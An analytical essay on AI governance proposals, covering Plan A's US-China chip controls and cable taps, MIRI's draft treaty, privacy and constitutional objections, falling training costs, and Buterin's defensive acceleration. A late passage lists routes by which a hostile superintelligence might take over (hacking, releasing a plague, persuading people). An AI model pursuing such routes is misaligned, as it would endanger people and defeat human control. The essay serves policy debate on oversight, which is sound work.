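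Network taps raise the most serious privacy problem, because they sit on the cables that carry whatever users send to a model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap computes hashes, short fingerprints from which nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data. An auditor can later challenge the operator to send the original data to a secure facility for checking. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a similar scheme, in which the inspector holds only signed hashes, may ask for a random sample, and receives a report in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand.

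This scheme would keep most users' messages away from a foreign inspector. But the operator would have to store the originals for as long as the inspector may ask for them, so the traffic couldn't have zero data retention, and another government might demand the stored messages.

Verification also works much better for large buildings than for small devices. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political difficulties with any detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons.

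### What Plan A asks for

Plan A is a recommendation in the form of a story, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text but is not a listed co-author, describes the two governments taking joint control of the supply of new AI chips and locating all existing ones. They then move the chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a country which hid the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

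Private companies keep training models, under a capability limit that the two governments raise together. Other countries join as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting" observers, and receive data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth in return. So the plan has no world government, but two governments would make the rules for most of the world. In the 2030s, the monitoring also extends beyond computing to special economic zones, where all the parties closely watch AI-driven industrial growth.

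The controls are meant to end once researchers are confident they have AIs they can trust, which happens around 2040 in the story. Governments then give those AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. This will not reassure anyone whose main fear is permanent power, because the handover would be hard to reverse.

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Alexander lists the proposed rules for hardware. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Customers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train models would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and would have to be able to prove that they are running the code they claim to run. Eventually, software on the chips would let either the United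 States or China halt the chips' work at any time.

### Pharmacies, taps and the Bill of Rights

Alexander compares these rules to American law on controlled substances such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, submit to inspections and prove that their premises are secure, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can read. Patients and doctors find this very annoying, but it hasn't turned the country into a surveillance state. Alexander expects Plan A to raise chip prices by perhaps a few per cent and to move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of regulatory burden among American industries. That is a guess, and he gives three different estimates in a footnote.

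The comparison works well for the factories, which are few and belong to large companies. Alexander also admits that another part of drug law, the ban on cocaine, led to no-knock raids and street searches. Cocaine differs because many people can make and sell it, so the comparison supports him only while AI chips stay hard to make. The comparison also leaves out data centres, where a tap on the cables could capture entire private conversations, which is far more intrusive than a drug inspector counting pills.

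Alexander's second comparison is with chip rules that, by his account, the Trump administration introduced in January 2026. They require chip makers to verify the identity of their customers and their customers' customers, certify physical security, and send chips to an outside laboratory for testing. He says he had not heard of these rules at the time and that, as far as he knows, none of the people who called Plan A dystopian had objected to them. His point about selective outrage is a good one, but he also says the rules came with a decision to sell certain chips to China. Governments commonly attach conditions to exports to a rival, and a permanent register of every large data centre at home would go considerably further.

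The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn makes the strongest case about privacy, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026). Plan A would put nearly all inference in places where governments could physically read it as plain text through optical taps. Plan A forecasts that the whole economy will run on AI by then, so people would start businesses, design products and run for office with the help of AI that the government could read. It would also stop the training of new open-weight models that people might run elsewhere.

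Plan A promises zero data retention for consumers, but 1a3orn thinks the promise covers little. By 1a3orn's account, the plan caps inference with zero retention at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, inference with a "probabilistic" version at 100 million, and inference with no such protection at 100 billion. If the world filled all three caps, zero retention would cover about one millionth of the total, the probabilistic version 0.1 per cent, and the unprotected category 99.9 per cent. The zero-retention cap equals one H100 for every 80,000 people on earth.

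These are proportions of computing power, and the proportion of private conversations could be much higher, because one chip can serve many people chatting with a small model. The largest cap also far exceeds the world's present stock of computing power, so the figures describe a future economy full of AI workers. Even so, Plan A would allow true zero retention only for models behind the frontier, and it would require data centres to log what AIs do in high-risk work, such as building robots or research relevant to engineered pandemics. Guards would carry those logs, along with some ordinary ones, to other data centres where safety researchers could study them.

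This weakens one of Alexander's arguments. He points out that AI companies already read people's chats. About a dozen OpenAI employees, for example, debated whether to report a user who later killed eight people in Canada. He says that only something like Plan A, with its zero data retention, would ever stop companies from reading chats. If 1a3orn is right about the caps, Plan A would stop this only for people content with older models.

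One of the plan's authors replied under 1a3orn's essay that surveillance would be worse without the deal, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about how developers train it. The author added that Plan A "would still work OK" without the ban on open weights and with much more zero-retention inference. This is a large concession, because it means the plan doesn't depend on its least private features. 1a3orn's other complaint is harder to answer. The deal contains elaborate threats to stop either country from leaving, but nothing comparable to make either government respect the privacy rules. The author answered that governments could turn authoritarian under every rival plan too, which is true but doesn't give this plan a way to enforce its privacy rules.

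Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects on similar grounds. In a passage reproduced in the AI Futures Project's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), he says that the verification system exists to "detect defection from the plan, rather than prevent abuse". He thinks the authors worry about companies gaining too much power but then give the state the means of repression, even though states committed most of the worst horrors of the past.

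The authors reply that the American government can already look inside data centres. The president can commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act or block a model with export controls. (According to Alexander, the government had recently banned Anthropic's Claude Fable for a time.) The authors think the taps would spread power, because the public and foreign governments would get to see what the American government can already see. Developers would have to publish nearly all their research and code, so outsiders could check both the companies and the regulators.

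But a government that must go to a company, give a reason and perhaps lose in court has less power than one with equipment already on the cable. Commenters on both essays made versions of this point. Publishing the training code would also help expose a model that someone had secretly trained to favour a president, but it wouldn't reveal that an agency was reading users' messages, and Krier is right on that narrower question. One author later granted that Plan A involves governments in AI more than they are today, and that this is "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects them to handle it badly.

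The writer Ramez Naam argues that Plan A's proposals violate "at minimum the spirit" of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. Naam accepts that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarianism, and supports outside audits of AI companies, but calls the plan "a recipe for authoritarianism". Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Naam in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) and does not endorse the plan either, replies that American government already violates the spirit of both amendments much more, and for worse reasons. Mowshowitz also says that Naam compares Plan A with a world in which unrestricted AI goes well, when he should compare it with what unrestricted AI would actually bring.

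Court rulings support Naam's objection more strongly for some controls than for others. In New York v. Burger (1987), the Supreme Court allowed inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries, so there is precedent for inspecting chip factories. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), it held that police generally need a warrant to get a customer's location history from a phone company, and years of conversations with an AI seem to deserve at least as much protection. A federal appeals court held in Junger v. Daley (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, so rules against publishing models or research would be open to challenge on that basis.

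### The draft treaty to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft published by MIRI, would stop the advance of AI altogether, potentially for decades. It proposes a coalition, starting with the United States and China, under an executive council. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is one hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model, and below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. People could keep using existing AI systems.

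The rules on hardware apply to clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $640,000 at the $40,000 per chip that Alexander gives. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. If the chips achieve half of that in practice, 16 of them do 1.6 × 10¹⁶ per second. The time to reach the ban is then

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years.

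The same cluster would reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week. The register would therefore cover university laboratories and small firms as well as large companies, but not gaming PCs, which are far less powerful than 16 H100s. The margin is deliberately wide because, according to Scher and colleagues, nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

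Intelligence agencies and police would look for undeclared chips by combining sales records, whistleblower reports, electricity-use data and short-notice inspections. The coalition would impose sanctions and visa bans on countries that refuse to join, and would "disrupt" their development of superintelligence if necessary. This regime is much more forceful than Plan A, though the agencies searching for hardware would still be looking for expensive equipment.

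A fixed FLOP limit gets weaker every year as algorithms improve. If researchers halved the FLOP needed for a given ability each year, then after five years a run at the limit would achieve what takes 32 times as many FLOP today. The draft therefore adds a different kind of control, a ban on research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement impossible to verify. Scher and colleagues describe these restrictions as narrow.

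But power meters can't detect algorithms, so the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers. Officials would ask scientists what they are working on and encourage colleagues to report them. Someone would also have to decide which ideas lead towards superintelligence, even though AI methods developed for one purpose often turn out to be useful for another. There is a precedent in American law, which since 1946 has restricted certain information about nuclear weapons even when a private person thinks of it. But most people who work with that information do so in government laboratories with security clearances, whereas AI research happens in companies and universities all over the world, and much of it is public.

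A country could enforce such a ban with ordinary courts and criminal law and remain a democracy, but of all the measures here, the ban gives the most support to fears about freedom of thought. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but judge this risk smaller than the risk on the present course. They also warn that verification will get harder the longer states wait, as AI hardware spreads and the bottlenecks in its supply chain ease.

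## If dangerous AI becomes cheap to build, must controls spread, or can decentralised defence replace them?

Limits on a few hundred large data centres work only while building a dangerous AI requires one. If better algorithms and training data keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, a model that fills a data centre today will eventually fit in one rack, and later on a desk. Regulators would then have to watch smaller and smaller machines, as Yudkowsky's falling ceiling on compute implies, or give up. In the extreme case, AI would resemble Bostrom's "easy nukes". This argument is stronger than Howard's point about pooled gaming PCs, because it doesn't require home computers to be powerful enough now.

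### How long would large data centres matter?

Three earlier estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* put the fall in required compute at about three- to fourfold a year. At a threefold rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take 100,000 ÷ 3⁸, or about 15, after eight years. More recent estimates are higher. In February 2026, Anson Ho gave a best guess of tenfold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher estimate.

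MIRI's draft treaty would register clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a 100,000-chip run will fit on 16 chips after ln(100,000 ÷ 16) ÷ ln *r* years:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 12.6 |
| 3 times | 8.0 |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 3.8 |
| 50 times | 2.2 |

The figure of 100,000 chips is an assumption, since nobody knows what a dangerous model would need. By Alexander's figure, the price of a given amount of computing power also falls 30 per cent a year, so the computing power of 16 chips, which costs $640,000 today, would cost about $165,000 after 3.8 years.

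Ho has little confidence in the exact rate, which rests on few data points, and gives two reasons it may not hold under strict controls. Much of the gain probably comes from better data, including data that a stronger model generates to teach a weaker one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Other gains grow with the size of the training run. In one set of experiments, the Transformer design behind current language models was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If nobody could train larger models, developers would have no stronger models to learn from and less chance to find out what works at scale. A cap on compute would therefore probably slow the fall in cost, but I doubt it would stop it.

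A single discovery could also make dangerous AI cheap to build ahead of schedule. One commenter on *AI 2040* thinks researchers will probably find and publish an algorithm that makes an AI superhumanly capable on modest hardware. In the same discussion, a participant favoured forbidding researchers to discuss certain ideas with each other, and would ideally have made it illegal to pay an AI researcher or train as one. These measures go well beyond the research ban in MIRI's draft treaty, and few people propose anything so drastic.

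### Plan A's deadline

Scott Alexander, who supports Plan A, concedes that much of the problem is real. He writes in *Introducing Plan A* that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, the United States and China can't make a deal that doesn't depend on trust, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Governments could slow the trend cheaply, but stopping it entirely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general slowdown of the economy.

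Plan A proposes that the two governments use the deal to finish the safety research within a decade or two, before training becomes that cheap. Alexander also wants them to hurry because arms-control agreements tend to collapse. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted little more than two years.

A decade is far too long at Ho's central rate, because the compute needed would fall by a factor of ten billion. So the plan has to slow algorithmic research too. American and Chinese regulators would jointly ban "egregiously dangerous research directions", though in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* the AI Futures Project denies that this creates a global central planner. But the plan also requires research to be published, which would give every permitted improvement to anyone with hidden chips.

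For now, consumer devices are a poor substitute for AI chips. According to Alexander in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips in different places. Plan A estimates that, at today's efficiency, training one frontier model on phones and computers would take 5 to 10 per cent of all those in the world, which nobody could assemble in secret. But if efficiency improved tenfold each year for three years, the same model would need only one device in 10,000 or 20,000. That is probably under a million machines, and criminals have hijacked larger networks.

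Plan A would limit consumer hardware only if production were heading for about twice its present level, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s if there is no AI-driven boom. Governments could then cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, which would work like a tax, or require new consumer chips to be unable to train AI. People could keep their laptops and wouldn't need licences for them. This is much milder than policing what people do at home, but such chips may be hard to design because games and AI rely on similar arithmetic. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, and by the next year miners had found ways around the limit. If people also got around limits on AI training, governments would have to tolerate it or start inspecting computers.

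The ban on new open-weight models would begin after 2030. Officials would stop companies from training and releasing new ones but wouldn't search for existing ones. The security reason, according to *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, is that developers will probably have to protect the weights of any model that matches top human experts. Alexander calls the ban "a genuine cost to freedom" but suspects that open-weight models might disappear anyway. Recent ones cost more than $100 million to train, and he doubts that companies would give away a model that cost $10 billion.

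Plan A would ban open weights but require that algorithms be published. Any company with enough compute could then build a comparable AI, and Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Alexander is less confident, and points out that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban without the duty to publish. The ban also gets harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, because a rule that binds a few large companies today would later have to bind universities and hobbyists.

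An industry letter hosted by Microsoft (2026) argues for keeping open weights on the grounds that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be "single points of failure". The companies behind the letter have a commercial interest in open models, but that doesn't make the point about defenders wrong.

### The danger of whoever runs the controls

More severe controls give their administrators more power. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay by an expert who advised the US government on export controls for AI chips, builds on this point by rejecting the comparison between AI chips and uranium. Large quantities of uranium are used to make bombs or electricity, and inspectors can control uranium without knowing anything about the people who use the electricity. AI chips, however, have countless legitimate uses.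 The expert spent months looking for a technical way to detect only the dangerous ones while keeping nearly everything else private, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

So the people in charge of a strict regime would monitor many private affairs and ration something the whole economy needs. The expert fears they could make their power permanent, especially while democracies are weakening, and that the result could be worse than extinction. Some people who want to restrain AI have a similar worry. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that many forms of international restraint tend to concentrate power, and that badly chosen ones would give authoritarian regimes an advantage.

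The expert still supports some export controls and checks on chip buyers, because the danger of such controls depends on how far they go. A register of large data centres gives officials a little leverage over big companies, while inspecting small clusters gives them leverage over almost everyone who does research. As training gets cheaper, governments come under pressure to move from registering large data centres to inspecting small clusters. They could resist that pressure more easily if people had some other protection against dangerous AI.

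### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is Vitalik Buterin's attempt to provide that protection. He set it out in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a month after Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin distrusts plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best. A recent example was OpenAI's board, which was supposed to protect the public but had just tried to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, without properly explaining why. The employees had sided with Altman.

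Buterin had also run nine small online polls asking whether people would rather let one group monopolise advanced AI or delay it by ten years for everyone. In every poll, a majority chose the delay. The respondents were not a random sample, but it's interesting that an audience with many libertarians preferred a delay to a monopoly.

His alternative is to speed up technologies that make defence easier, because people who can protect themselves have less need of a powerful protector. He cites Switzerland, where mountains helped a very decentralised country survive among stronger neighbours. If computers are secure, the police have less reason to invade privacy in pursuit of hackers. Bostrom's panopticon has to catch everyone who might attack, whereas Buterin wants attacks to fail even when nobody catches the attacker. He divides defence into four kinds:

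- Physical defence includes infrastructure that survives a war or a broken supply chain. Starlink's satellite internet, for example, helped keep Ukraine connected after the Russian invasion.
- Biological defence includes cleaner indoor air, early detection of new diseases and vaccines that local laboratories can make quickly from open-source instructions.
- Cyber defence includes secure hardware and cryptography. With a zero-knowledge proof, people can show that they are citizens of a country without revealing which citizens they are.
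- Information defence is for cases where people disagree about who the attacker is. Community Notes, on X, displays corrections that users with differing political views both find helpful.

Buterin calls d/acc a subspecies of e/acc, but d/acc is more selective about which technologies to speed up than Verdon's movement, which favours faster progress in general. Buterin thinks that if attack becomes easier than defence, decentralisation won't last. In his follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), he argues that such a world faces a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone "positioning themselves as a protector" and staying in power permanently. He also takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously and accepts some government intervention.

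The follow-up answers critics who said defence would take decades while superintelligence might arrive in a few years. Buterin first proposes legal liability, mainly for people who use AI but also for companies that build or offer it. He would consider making the owners of hacked equipment liable too, which would give them a reason to secure it. Liability doesn't depend on a compute threshold that soon becomes outdated. California's failed SB 1047, for example, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and DeepSeek then trained a leading model for a reported $6 million. But a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe, and Buterin admits liability won't restrain armies.

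If liability weren't enough, Buterin would support the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. New industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could switch off a rival's machines and keep their own running. Consumer devices would be exempt, and Buterin thinks the nuisance of a weekly connection would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to them. Even so, the scheme is hard to call decentralised, because each of the three bodies could halt industrial AI worldwide by refusing to sign.

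Buterin presents both measures as ways to gain time. He writes that a task that needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop five years later. Ho's best guess of a tenfold fall each year gives much the same result, since after five years a run that needed 100,000 chips would need only one.

### Would defence keep up?

Defence has its best chance in software. Attackers and defenders can use the same AI to look for flaws, and a mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of error for good. Installing the fixes is the hard part, because defenders have to reach every hospital that runs an old system, while an attacker needs only one that they missed.

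Biological attacks are harder to defend against because people can't be patched like software. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades because 60 per cent of people wear a mask when their air tester detects the virus and stay at home if they are infected. Even if those people neither caught nor spread the disease, the other 40 per cent could sustain an outbreak if each case would otherwise infect more than 2.5 people. A measles case infects roughly 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity, so air filters would have to cut transmission of something that contagious by about 80 to 86 per cent before precautions by 60 per cent of people could end the outbreak. That may be possible with enough money, but someone has to install the filters before an attack, in poor countries as well as rich ones. An attacker could also look for a pathogen that doesn't spread through the air.

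These measures are worth having anyway, and cleaner air and safer software don't threaten anyone's freedom. Some of the measures involve monitoring, though using sensors to detect a virus is much less intrusive than using cameras to find suspects. In Buterin's scenario for 2042, many public places have sensors, and he relies on cryptography to stop anyone from using the data to follow individuals.

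Superintelligence is a harder case for decentralised defence, as Buterin knows. He points out that an AI would have to take over by some route, such as hacking computers, releasing a plague or persuading people, and that d/acc would make these harder. But a much more intelligent opponent might find another route. Buterin's optimism also draws on problems such as smog and the hole in the ozone layer, which people had years to notice and correct. A hostile superintelligence might not allow a second attempt. The ozone example also supports controls as well as defence, since governments solved that problem with a treaty restricting certain chemicals.

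In 2023 Buterin came close to accepting the critics' third premise. He wrote that somebody will eventually build a superintelligent AI unless a world government can stop "every small group of people hacking on individual GPUs". He doesn't want such a government. His long-term answer is for people to merge with AI, first through brain–computer interfaces and perhaps later by uploading their minds. This is very speculative, and it would have to happen before the small groups succeed.

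### Does a race disperse power?

Without controls, power could still become concentrated. Alexander argues that if AIs remain obedient, an unregulated race will probably end with one company dominating AI as Google dominates search. That company would gain far more than Google did, because its AIs could do most of the world's paid work. Its government might then seize it, merge with it or lose power to it. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, the race ended in human extinction or, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, "an irreversible concentration of power". Under Plan A's shared limit, 10 to 15 companies would instead have AIs of about equal ability.

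Accelerationists answer that competition and open models will stop anyone from getting far ahead. Falling training costs support this, because a monopoly on a leading model won't last if rivals can reproduce it a year later with a tenth of the compute. The trend that makes narrow controls fail therefore also makes a permanent private monopoly less likely, and it's inconsistent to cite it for only one of these effects. But a company with a thousand times as many chips can still run a thousand times as many copies of an equally good AI. If its AIs also speed up its own research, rivals may stay behind even if they can copy each model a year later.

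Buterin doubts that a balance among many AIs would hold by itself. Ethereum's developers worked hard for years, without help from market forces, to stop any one program from running most of the network, and the leading program's share fell from over 70 per cent to under 45. He expects a balance among superintelligent AIs to be even less stable, because the strongest could improve itself and leave the others behind.

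### Buterin's comment on Plan A

In July 2026 Buterin responded to the fight over Plan A in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces. He thinks the two sides disagree mainly about how fast AI will advance. He sides with the critics if AI is an ordinary technology but is closer to Plan A if superintelligence is coming by 2030, and he doesn't know which is true. In the second case, he calls the plan naive but thinks every alternative would be "naive squared". He also criticises opponents who worry about the plan's effect on freedom but don't see superintelligence itself as a concentration of power.

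Buterin then distinguishes between kinds of "pause button". Plan A includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which, if it works, would let any one of a few powers shut down AI computing worldwide. He prefers this to a button that lets the same few powers cut off their enemies and exempt themselves. The distinction is useful because many critics treat every pause as the same grab for power. A universal shutdown also hurts whoever orders it, so it is a poor tool for ordinary repression. It could still be an effective threat, particularly for a country that depends less on AI than its rivals do.

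Buterin also proposes that the two sides agree in advance on what would change their minds. Possible triggers include an extreme pandemic, unemployment above 25 per cent or an attack by killer robots. If enough of them occurred within a set time, everyone would become more open to a slowdown. Accelerationists could sign the agreement because they expect the triggers never to occur, and worriers because they expect them to occur.

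Mowshowitz agrees that the speed of AI progress is the crux, and accepts that Plan A would be a serious mistake if superintelligence weren't coming before 2050. He likes d/acc but thinks it wouldn't be enough against superintelligence. He also asks who would agree to the triggers and why anyone would honour the agreement, since people have already rushed past many supposed red lines.

The triggers are also a problem. Mass unemployment could come from an ordinary depression, and a pandemic or a robot attack would confirm the danger only after many people had died. By then, training might have become too cheap for a pause on large data centres to achieve much. Before any trigger occurred, governments would also have to install the means of pausing, which opponents of Plan A now reject.
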